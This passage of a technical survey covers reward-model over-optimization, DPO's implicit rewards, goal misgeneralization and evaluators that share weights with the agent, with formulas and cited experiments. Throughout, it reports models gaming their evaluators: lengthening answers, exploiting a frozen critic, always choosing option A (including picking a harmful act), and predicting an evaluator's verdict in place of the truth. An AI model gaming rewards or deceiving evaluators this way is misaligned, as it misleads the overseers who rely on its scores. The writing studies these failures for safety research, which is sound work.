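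$$\frac{dR_{\text{RL}}}{dd} = \alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gain peaks at about 1.79, where $d^* = e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$ and the KL divergence is about 20. If training continues to a KL divergence of about 148, the policy is back at its starting quality. A slightly better proxy, with $\beta = 0.3$, moves the peak to a KL divergence of about 106 and raises the peak gain to about 3.09. In the experiments, larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ for reinforcement learning hardly changed.

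For best-of-$n$ sampling, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the KL divergence follows from the number of answers:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This grows slowly, to about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000, and the prediction held.

They interpret the two constants as two kinds of error. Ordinary noise, as in the calculation with normal errors, causes part of the shortfall and affects $\alpha$. They attribute the downturn, and so most of $\beta$, to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

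Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling to reach the same gold score, but the relationship between proxy and gold scores looked similar for both methods. Using an evaluator only in training therefore doesn't avoid the problem. Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement-learning curve even fits methods that train no reward model.

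The experiment judged the proxies against a gold model that was itself only a stand-in for people, and it could not measure how far that model departed from what people want. Gao and colleagues thought their language models were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

### What larger models have added

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work since 2022 and reports the same rise and fall across training methods and model sizes. Larger evaluators help, but they do not eliminate reward hacking. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a language model trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*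 (2026) studied models that handle both images and text. Its best combination, a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward and clean data, still had a reward-hacking rate of 11.9%.

More training data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analysed a model in which true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If an agent learns about them from $M$ comparisons and can move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from its starting policy, its gain is at most

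$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is one half, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 41%. Under the formula, once $K$ passes the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the limit and may do harm. Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew roughly as the square root of $\log M$, even when about a third of the labels were flipped.

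An evaluator that is more accurate on ordinary examples can perform worse when a model is optimized against it. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered directly. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on stories by people. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the gold judge gave higher ratings to the models trained with the direct judges.

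The larger writer also peaked earlier. Under a reasoning judge, a writer with 4 billion parameters peaked at about step 320, and one with 8 billion at about step 130. Gao and colleagues had found that larger policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence as smaller ones. The results may be compatible, since a larger model could reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps, but developers can't assume that a training length that suited one model will suit another.

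The gold judge may also have missed flaws in the stories. In one setting where the direct judge did better, 94% of the writer's stories at the writer's peak opened with the same line. Raychev and colleagues showed 80 pairs of stories to a different model, which chose the directly judged writer's story only 42 times, so the ranking may not reflect what human readers would prefer.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why average accuracy is not enough. It constructs a prediction model whose errors are small on average but concentrated on the options that optimization selects. The model predicts that its recommended option will have a payoff close to the best achievable, when the actual payoff is zero.

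Gui and colleagues show how narrow that region is in best-of-$n$ sampling. With 64 answers, the winner comes from about the top 1% of scores half the time, so an evaluator can do well on an ordinary benchmark and still misjudge the answers likely to be selected. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with up to 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, answers in the top eighth of scores were at least as good as average. The other six combinations were all in programming. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best with two answers, and with 32 the share of correct programs was about 6 percentage points lower. For three others, selecting by score gave worse results than not selecting, regardless of the number of answers. One of those three was a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, the same size as the one whose scores had looked safely light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues.

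Evaluators can also mislead a step-by-step search. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a learned verifier selected which partial solutions to continue. In one comparison, this search was at first more than 20% ahead of plain repeated sampling, but it was about 5% behind once the sample size reached 32. The decline was worse on harder problems.

### A critic that approved of broken robots

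In *Shape Your Body*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) provide an unusually direct test of a planner searching against a frozen critic. They trained a policy to walk with many robot bodies in simulation, together with a critic that predicts how well the policy will do with a given body. They then froze both and repeatedly adjusted a robot's design in the direction that raised the critic's prediction, changing hundreds of numbers, including masses, joint limits and motor strengths. One version of the search was unconstrained, and the other penalized moves away from a known good design.

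The table gives averages over three starting designs. The return measures how well the simulated robot actually walked. It is on a different scale from the prediction, so the two columns can be compared only by whether they rise or fall.

| Robot | Search | Prediction, start to end | Return at start | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2, four legs | Free | 2.4 to 6.2 | 27.6 | 14.1 | 8.7 |
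| Unitree Go2, four legs | With penalty | 2.4 to 5.8 | 27.6 | 41.6 | 41.8 |
| MIT Humanoid | Free | 2.3 to 5.6 | 0.2 | 14.3 | 2.4 |
| MIT Humanoid | With penalty | 2.3 to 5.4 | 0.2 | 29.6 | 31.4 |
| Golem, six legs | Free | 0.6 to 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Golem, six legs | With penalty | 0.6 to 5.2 | 2.3 | 17.7 | 20.0 |

The free search always ended with the higher prediction and the worse robot because it found the particular designs that the critic overrated. The critic did not overrate unusual designs in general. When Bohlinger and Peters tried random designs at growing distances from the good one, the predictions fell along with the returns.

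The critic had three output heads, each with its own prediction. In a separate test, Bohlinger and Peters exaggerated the changes that a successful search had made. Doubling the changes to Golem raised the disagreement among the heads from 0.01 to 0.08, while the return was still good, at 21.2. Tripling them raised the disagreement to 0.23 and cut the return to 9.6, even though the average prediction was highest at that point. Disagreement therefore rose before performance collapsed. But when Bohlinger and Peters tried to use it to limit the search, it was unreliable, because the heads' predictions sometimes agreed even for disastrous designs. The heads had been trained on the same data and shared part of their network.

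The critic also contributed less to the penalized search's success than it appears from the table. A search that ignored the critic and only moved towards the known good design improved the Go2's return by an average of 19.6 over ten starting designs, compared with 20.6 for the search that used both. When the search started from the good design itself, the critic added about 1 point to a return of 41. The experiment is strong evidence that unrestricted search can exploit a frozen critic, but weaker evidence that a restricted search gains much from one.

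### Defences and what they cost

Developers can retrain an evaluator as they discover its mistakes. If they don't retrain it, they have to limit how the search can use it.

**Staying close to the starting policy** is the most common defence, usually through a KL penalty in training. This limits the possible gain as well as the possible harm. In Aouad and colleagues' model, a KL divergence of 2 limits improvement to two standard deviations, even with a perfect evaluator. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) similarly warns that a penalty on each token restricts what a policy can learn. When Raychev and colleagues weakened the penalty from 0.1 to 0.002, the writer's best gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 on an Elo scale, as used in chess.

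A penalty may also only slow training down. Gao and colleagues found that training with a penalty produced the same gold score at a given KL divergence as training without one, so the penalty worked like stopping early, though they cautioned that this might depend on their settings. A penalty also relies on a good starting point. When Bohlinger and Peters replaced Golem's good reference design with random ones, searching with the usual penalty cut the robot's average return from 2.33 to 0.06. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example in which selection lowers true reward from the beginning, because the evaluator's largest error falls on an answer that the starting policy already gives often.

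**Pessimistic ensembles** use several evaluators and distrust plans on which they disagree. A planner can take the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the disagreement from the average:

$$S(p) = \text{mean}_i\, r_i(p) - k\,\text{sd}_i\, r_i(p)$$

Suppose three evaluators each give the delivery robot's towpath a score of 3, and give a strange detour scores of 12, 2 and 1. A planner that ranks routes by their lowest score would choose the towpath, even though the detour has the higher average, 5. The same rule would reject an excellent new route if only one of the evaluators had learned to recognize it.

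An ensemble also takes several times the computation and, like layered monitors, loses much of its value if its members make the same mistakes. In the opening calculation, averaging four evaluators with independent errors would raise the true value of the plan chosen from 1,000 from 2.29 to about 2.90. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the value would rise only to about 2.54, and adding more evaluators could not raise it above 2.65. The robot critic's heads showed this weakness when they failed to flag some disasters, although three heads on a partly shared network are a weak form of ensemble.

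**Sampling from the top fraction** replaces the single best plan with a random choice among, for instance, the best 1% of the plans that the starting policy would propose. This is also known as quantilization. If bad plans make up a share $P(B)$ of the proposals and the planner samples from the top fraction $q$, then

$$P(B \mid \text{top } q) \le \frac{P(B)}{q}$$

The limit holds however badly the evaluator is wrong, because even if every bad plan reaches the top fraction, each is only one of the many plans there that could be drawn. In the example with faults, sampling from the top 1% gives an average true value of about 1.87, whereas picking the highest-rated of 100,000 plans gives almost zero. Picking the highest-rated of 1,000 plans does better, averaging 2.07 even with the faults, but to choose 1,000 a developer has to know roughly where the faults begin to matter.

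Turner objected that a random choice among high-scoring plans could still be disastrous, and the formula confirms that the risk remains. Faults affect one in 10,000 proposed plans but one in 100 chosen plans. That rate may be acceptable if a fault delays a parcel, but not if it injures a child. Choosing from a smaller top fraction of plans increases the risk, and the threshold theorem of Kwa and colleagues describes the limit when errors are heavy-tailed.

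A simpler way to limit selection is to cap the number of candidates. Gui and colleagues used half of their labelled answers to find reward models whose top scores were unreliable and to choose a cap for each, then tested the caps on the other half. On the six failing combinations, the caps raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points compared with always choosing from 32 candidates. A rule that favoured high-ranked answers without always taking the top one did about as well. Developers need answers of known quality to set a cap this way, and the test can't show that a larger search would be safe.

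Shortening an agent's planning horizon reduces the number of plans it can consider. A robot with three options at each corner has 243 possible plans for the next five corners and more than 14 million for the next 15. If one plan in 10,000 triggers a fault, the shorter search has about a 2.4% chance of including one, and the longer search almost certainly does. These figures come from counting plans, not from an experiment. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related theorem about limits on capability in general. For any amount of information about what people want, however small, there is a reward function containing only that much from which a sufficiently constrained agent can still benefit.

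An agent with a short planning horizon can't predict later consequences. The robot might take a clear path that ends at a locked gate six corners away. Designers usually add a critic to estimate the value of what lies beyond the horizon, as in Murphy's planning rule. The planner then favours states that the critic overrates, so a shorter horizon makes the agent's choices depend more on the critic's errors.

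## Does removing the reward model remove the problem?

If optimizing against a reward model exposes its errors, developers might do better without one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on people's comparisons of answers. The trained model has no separate scoring part, so researchers can use DPO to test values that are spread throughout the model, with the same data that would otherwise train a reward model.

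### How comparisons can train a policy directly

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal of training with human feedback, which is a high reward $r$ minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For any reward, this problem has a known best policy, which multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward:

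$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. The same equation, solved for the reward, gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between two answers' rewards affects which one people choose. Both answers have the same prompt and therefore the same $Z(x)$, which cancels. If $y_w$ is the answer that people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected, the policy can learn by minimizing

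$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

This is the loss that trains a reward model, with $\hat r$, the policy's implicit reward, in place of the reward model's score.

Suppose the delivery robot starts out taking the park path on 80% of trips, the main road on 15% and the towpath on 5%, and the three routes have rewards of 1, 2 and 3. If $\beta$ is 1, the best policy takes them on 51%, 26% and 23% of trips. The implicit rewards are −0.46, 0.54 and 1.54, which are one point apart, like the original rewards. The park path has the lowest implicit reward, but the robot still takes it on about half its trips, because implicit reward measures how much training has changed a route's probability, not how high that probability is. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 would raise the towpath's share from 23% to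 59%.

In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing and dialogue, and was much simpler to run. *Direct Preference Optimization* also includes a proof that, under mild assumptions, DPO's implicit reward can express any reward function, except for an added amount that depends only on the prompt.

With unlimited data, training with a reward model and training with DPO lead to equally good policies if the networks can represent both the true reward and the best policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the cases where they can't. If only the policy network is too limited, training with a reward model does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well. If both are too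 limited, the methods do equally well when the two networks have matching limits, and otherwise either can do better.

A reward model can also learn faster than DPO when data is limited. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's error is at least proportional to $d/n$, while a reward model designed to use only a few features can reduce its error to about $k \log d / n$. For 10,000 features of which 10 matter, the first expression is about 100 times the second, ignoring constants. A separate reward model can therefore be worth training even if developers delete it afterwards.

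### Over-optimization without a reward model

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether these methods over-optimize. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using about 92,000 comparisons. They tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same gap in implicit reward. For each method they tried seven values of $\beta$, and GPT-4 judged how often a model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

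With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point, much as it does with a reward model. Under weak penalties, models did best after about a quarter of the training data, then got worse while their KL divergence kept growing. The smallest model over-optimized almost immediately. The largest was more stable, and showed little or no over-optimization with IPO. The win rate followed a similar rise and fall in a smaller set of runs that used a different model and data about helpfulness and harmlessness.

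Developers would have had little warning of the decline, because among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons was closely related to the win rate. DPO is known to exploit answer length, but correcting for length did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

The study shows that the problem persists without a reward model. It doesn't show whether the problem gets better or worse, because it compared direct methods only with one another, not with a policy trained against a reward model on the same data. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers direct methods more susceptible than those that use a reward model. It reduced the decline by reweighting the training objective to account for the starting policy's distribution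 of answers, which helped most when the penalty was weak.

The cause also seems to differ. A reward model can wrongly score unfamiliar answers that the policy writes during training. DPO training normally uses a fixed set of answers, so there is no faulty reward model for the policy to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to a loss with too few constraints. It depends only on the gap between the two answers in each comparison and doesn't determine what happens to the probability of every other answer.

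Suppose a policy starts by giving the preferred and rejected answers a probability of 20% each. Training lowers the preferred answer to 10% and the rejected one to 1%. With a $\beta$ of 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.10, although the policy now gives the preferred answer half as often. Other answers, which nobody compared, rise from 60% to 89%, and the loss is the same whether they are good or bad.

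Rafailov and colleagues give an even simpler example with three possible answers and two comparisons, one favouring the first answer over the second and the other the reverse. If the starting policy gave these two answers equally often, a policy that splits its answers evenly between them minimizes the loss. So does one that almost always gives the third answer, which nobody has rated. The KL penalty in the original goal should rule this out, but in DPO it acts only through the answers in the dataset.

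They also tried the three methods on a small decision tree that imitates text generation, with a single comparison to learn from. All three shifted a substantial share of probability to sequences outside the training data, though the results varied between runs. Some of this shift may be necessary, since in the summarization experiments the preferred answers became less probable even while the win rate was still rising.

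This difference in cause affects how developers can respond. A policy that exploits a reward model produces its strange answers during training, when people can label them and correct the reward model. With DPO on a fixed dataset, developers must sample from the policy themselves to find out which answers have become more likely.

### One network, two ways of scoring

An implicit reward can also serve as an evaluator of other answers, which allows a close comparison with an ordinary reward model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from the same language models, with the same data and the same loss. The only difference was how they computed the score:

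$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = u^\top h_{x,y}, \qquad r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In the explicit version, $h_{x,y}$ is the network's internal representation of the whole prompt and answer, and $u$ is a linear head, the small layer added to the network in an ordinary reward model. The implicit version uses the probabilities the network assigns to the answer's tokens.

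To see what each version learns, Razin and colleagues calculated how one training step on a comparison changes the score of a new answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. If the internal representations stay fixed, the explicit score changes by

$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}(\bar x, \bar y) \approx \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \big\rangle$$

Because the learning rate $\eta$ and the factor $g$ are positive, the score rises if the network represents the new answer more like the preferred answer than the rejected one. Language models tend to represent texts with similar meanings in similar ways, so the update also tends to raise the score of an answer that makes the preferred answer's point in other words.

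The change in an implicit score also depends on the individual tokens, because it is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new answer and one from a training answer. When the contexts are similar, a pair of matching tokens pushes the new answer's score in the same direction as the training answer's, but a pair of different tokens can push it the opposite way. Suppose people prefer an answer that begins with "Yes". Training makes "Yes" more probable as the first word. The probabilities of all possible first words add up to 1, so "Certainly" may become less probable, which lowers the score of an answer that begins with "Certainly" even if it has the same meaning.

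In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained four small language models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of evaluator ranked the original answers perfectly. On reworded answers, the explicit evaluator was still right every time, but the implicit one was right only about 2% of the time. It had learned to favour certain phrases, which led it to rank reworded disagreement above reworded agreement.

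The differences were smaller on realistic data. This table gives average accuracy for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Linear head | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Reworded or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
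| Mathematics | New examples of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit version did better on new wording, but after training on chat, the implicit version was about 10 points better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for this reversal open. The near-tie in the last row is weak evidence for either version, because both scored close to chance.

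Some researchers had suggested another reason for the weakness of implicit rewards. An implicit reward model has to raise the probability of good answers, so it might have to learn to produce them, which is often harder than recognizing them. Razin and colleagues tested this with the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the round-trip problem that Leike and colleagues used as an analogy. On new maps, the implicit model told correct trips from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, even though it could not write any correct trips itself.

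They also prove that, in general, a network's implicit reward can be accurate without making its behaviour good. A policy can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one while raising the total probability of correct answers by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If the policy starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of answering correctly and the factor is 100, it can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still answer correctly only once in ten million attempts. The robot that ranks the park path last but takes it half the time is a milder case.

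These experiments measured how well each version ranks answers, not how a policy trained with it behaves, and Rafailov and colleagues had found little connection between the two. Sensitivity to wording is a reason to expect DPO to teach phrases more readily than meanings, but it doesn't prove that a given policy has learned only phrases. A newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), tests whether reward models adapt to different people's preferences. An implicit reward from an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 55.4%, while four explicit models of similar size scored between 61.9% and 70.0%. This agrees with the finding about implicit rewards, but it is weak evidence because the models had different training data.

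### Shortcuts in the comparisons

The comparisons themselves can also favour the wrong feature. To avoid paying for human or AI judges, some developers have a large and a small language model answer every prompt, and label the large model's answer as the better one. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show why this can go wrong even if the large model really does write better answers. Suppose a stylistic feature, such as a bulleted list, appears in a share $p_c$ of the large model's answers and $p_r$ of the small one's. Someone who looked only at that feature could identify the preferred answer with accuracy

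$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

If the shares are 80% and 30%, the accuracy is 75%. Collecting more comparisons from the same two models doesn't reduce that accuracy. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) likewise shows, for a simplified policy, that DPO can lower its loss by relying on features that happen to accompany good answers.

Curci and colleagues trained six models with DPO on answers from many models, ranked by an AI judge, and all six improved on average. When the answers came from a single pair of models, half got worse, and the rest stayed the same or gained much less. In a further test on a model the prompts were originally designed for, the mixed data raised the average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs lowered it by 0.1. Even without a judge, using more models to write the answers recovered part of the loss for most models tested.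 A reward model could learn the same shortcuts from these comparisons, but Curci and colleagues didn't train one.

### What this means for Turner's argument

Turner warned against agents that aim at a grader's scores. A DPO policy has no separate grader to aim at, in training or afterwards, but further training can still make it worse. Avoiding a grader is therefore not enough to give an agent good values.

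These results don't contradict Turner, who allowed grades in training and never claimed that every policy without a grader would value the right thing. They bear on how to get the intended values into the agent, the step his essays treat most briefly. On that step, they favour Shah, who expected mistakes in the training signal to produce an agent with slightly wrong values.

Turner's other main claim, that an agent with imperfect values has no reason to seek out situations where those values fail, remains untested. The models in these experiments wrote summaries and answered questions. They did not search through plans or reflect on their own weaknesses, so the results can't show whether an agent that did these things would avoid its own errors.

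### Correct rewards and the wrong goal

Shah's concern applies even when every reward in training is correct. Shah proposed the name *goal misgeneralization* for cases in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which developers or users give the model a faulty goal. If all the delivery robot's safe practice trips happened to follow the canal, it might learn to stay near water rather than keep away from children.

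*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. Its best-known agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of each level, dodges obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still crossed the level skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

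The raw success rate can hide this failure. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59% of levels with random coin positions, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, because the coin is often in an agent's path. The trained agent's small advantage may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Varied training helps a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent that had seen coins only in the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere. Designers can use this remedy only if they know which two things to separate, as these experimenters did.

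CoinRun also shows why the failure is typical of spread-out values. The game had a perfect evaluator, a rule that rewarded getting the coin, but that rule shaped the agent only during training. An agent that could check its plans against the rule would have seen that running past the coin earns nothing.

A learned evaluator might not have helped. The agent had trained with a critic, and Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images with and without a coin and found no discernible difference. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. When the researchers made that wall passable, the agent went through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, moving away from the place its critic rated highest. The policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall,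 so they had learned different wrong goals from the same correct reward.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explored whether a CoinRun agent could avoid the error by asking a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Their results suggested that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. Such an agent cannot notice that the coin has moved, so it has no reason to treat the situation as unfamiliar.

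### Newer evidence on learned goals

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether the wrong goals follow a pattern. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a given shape and colour in mazes. Twelve learned to find one kind of object, and the other 96 learned one kind and then a second. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering every pair from a set of 24, and recorded which object it reached first.

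The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent and predicted the agent's choices from the difference between scores, using the same formula that reward models use for human preferences. The scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. An agent can therefore behave as if it were consulting a table of values, even when its designers didn't give it one.

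Those values also depended on the order of training. The agent still valued features of its first goal after it had learned to pursue a second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as a shape, the agent valued that feature more and the new feature less than it otherwise would have. This suggests that if developers try to correct an agent's values by further training, the old values may persist alongside the new ones.

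Shape influenced these agents more than colour did. But in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of trials. Which feature an agent learns evidently depends on details of the task and the network, so designers can't assume it will be the one they have in mind.

Language models can fail in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and put the correct answer at option A in every training example. A fixed rule rewarded correct answers, so there was no reward model to exploit. They then tested ten models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on questions with the options shuffled.

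Many of the models had learned to choose A. When trained on shuffled options, one 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 82% of questions correctly and chose A on 26% of them. When trained with the answer always at A, it answered 31% correctly and chose A on 94%. Some larger Qwen models kept most of their accuracy under the same training, but size alone did not predict which models would.

The models could often still solve the problems. In one 3-billion-parameter model, an AI judge found that on 66% of all questions, the model chose a wrong option even though its written reasoning supported the correct answer. A stricter check, which looked only for the correct final number, put the figure at 19%. By either measure, training had led this model to choose wrong options on some questions it could work out correctly.

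The habit also spread beyond mathematics. A 1.5-billion-parameter model chose A on about 77% of 50 questions about other subjects, up from 27%. Given a choice between a harmful act and honest work, it picked the harmful act in 84% of samples when that was option A and never when it was option B. This test used a single prompt, and it shows a preference for option A, not for harm. But if an agent acted on the choice, the harm would be the same. Some models recovered after 200 further training steps on shuffled questions, but two of this model's three runs still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects.

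Developers can shuffle answer options more easily than they can separate a true answer from one that people would judge to be true. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct in training. An agent that reports what it believes and an agent that predicts its evaluator's verdict give the same answers whenever the evaluator is right. Their answers differ only when the evaluator is wrong, which in this case happens only after training.

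The theorem formalises the mother's difficulty, which is that she can't tell evaluation-child from value-child while her judgement is sound. It rules out certainty but doesn't give a probability for the dishonest outcome. It also leaves open methods that use an agent's internal activity as well as its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues point out that the theorem applies to systems without goals of their own, such as Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, so a separate guardrail trained only on people's verdicts could learn to predict the verdicts instead of the harm.

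## Should the evaluator share weights with the agent?

A separate evaluator that never changes can become less accurate as the agent learns, because the agent starts to produce answers unlike those the evaluator learned to judge. An evaluator that shares the agent's weights keeps up with the agent, but an update meant to improve the agent's answers can make the evaluator more lenient instead.

Leniency appears as an extra term in the mathematics. Suppose an agent with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y)$. If a separate evaluator gives the answer a score of $r(y)$, the average score rises fastest in the direction

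$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

This makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the score also depends on $\theta$, the direction becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(y)\big]$$

If the evaluator shares weights with the agent, the gradient of the expected score includes an extra term that raises the scores of answers the agent already gives. Many training algorithms leave this term out by treating each score as a fixed number, but their updates still change weights that the evaluator uses.

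Suppose the delivery robot takes the park path on 80% of trips, the main road on 15% and the towpath on 5%, and scores them 1, 2 and 3. Its average score is 1.25. If it moves all its park trips to the towpath, the average rises to 2.85. If it keeps the same routes but scores the park path 3 instead of 1, the average also rises to 2.85.

### A theorem in favour of sharing

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) make the most explicit argument for sharing weights, in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*. They trained a language model to translate planning problems from English into PDDL, a formal language for such problems. A conventional program called a solver then searches for a plan. The solver can show that the formal problem has a solution, but it has no access to the English. If the model's reward depends only on whether the solver succeeds, the model can therefore increase its reward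 by leaving a goal or constraint out of the translation, which makes the problem easier.

The model has three roles. As an actor, it writes the translation. As a judge, it predicts whether the solver will succeed. As an editor, it uses the solver's error messages to repair a failed translation, up to five times. The three roles share about 95% of the weights, and each has about 1.7% to itself. The actor earns 1 point if the solver succeeds on its first translation, plus 0.3 times the judge's score.

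Zhang and colleagues argue that sharing leaves the actor less room to cheat. Let $J(\theta)$ be the actor's expected reward and $C(\theta)$ the share of its translations that are really correct. For some positive constant $a$, they define a hacking gradient:

$$g = \nabla J(\theta) - a\,\nabla C(\theta)$$

The vector $g$ points in the direction in which reward grows fastest without a matching growth in correctness. A small step $\Delta\theta$ of length 1 has a hacking gain of $g \cdot \Delta\theta$, which is largest when the step points along $g$. If the components of $g$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest possible gain averages about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of weights the step can change.

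A separate actor can change all $P$ of its weights. For a shared network, the theorem counts only steps that leave the judge and the editor as they were, and under its assumptions such steps can change only the actor's $h$ private weights:

$$\text{separate: about } \sigma\sqrt{P}, \qquad \text{shared: at most about } \sigma\sqrt{h}, \qquad \text{ratio: } \sqrt{h/P}$$

If 2% of the weights are private, sharing cuts the worst-case gain to $\sqrt{0.02}$, or about 14%, of what a separate actor of the same size could achieve.

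The proof covers only one small training step. It assumes that the hacking gradient is equally likely to point in any direction, with the same $\sigma$ in both designs. It also assumes that the judge's and editor's training together respond to every possible change in the shared weights. If their training ignores $k$ directions, the bound becomes $\sigma\sqrt{h+k}$. If 2% of the weights are private and training ignores another 10% of directions, this bound is about 35% of the bound for a separate actor.

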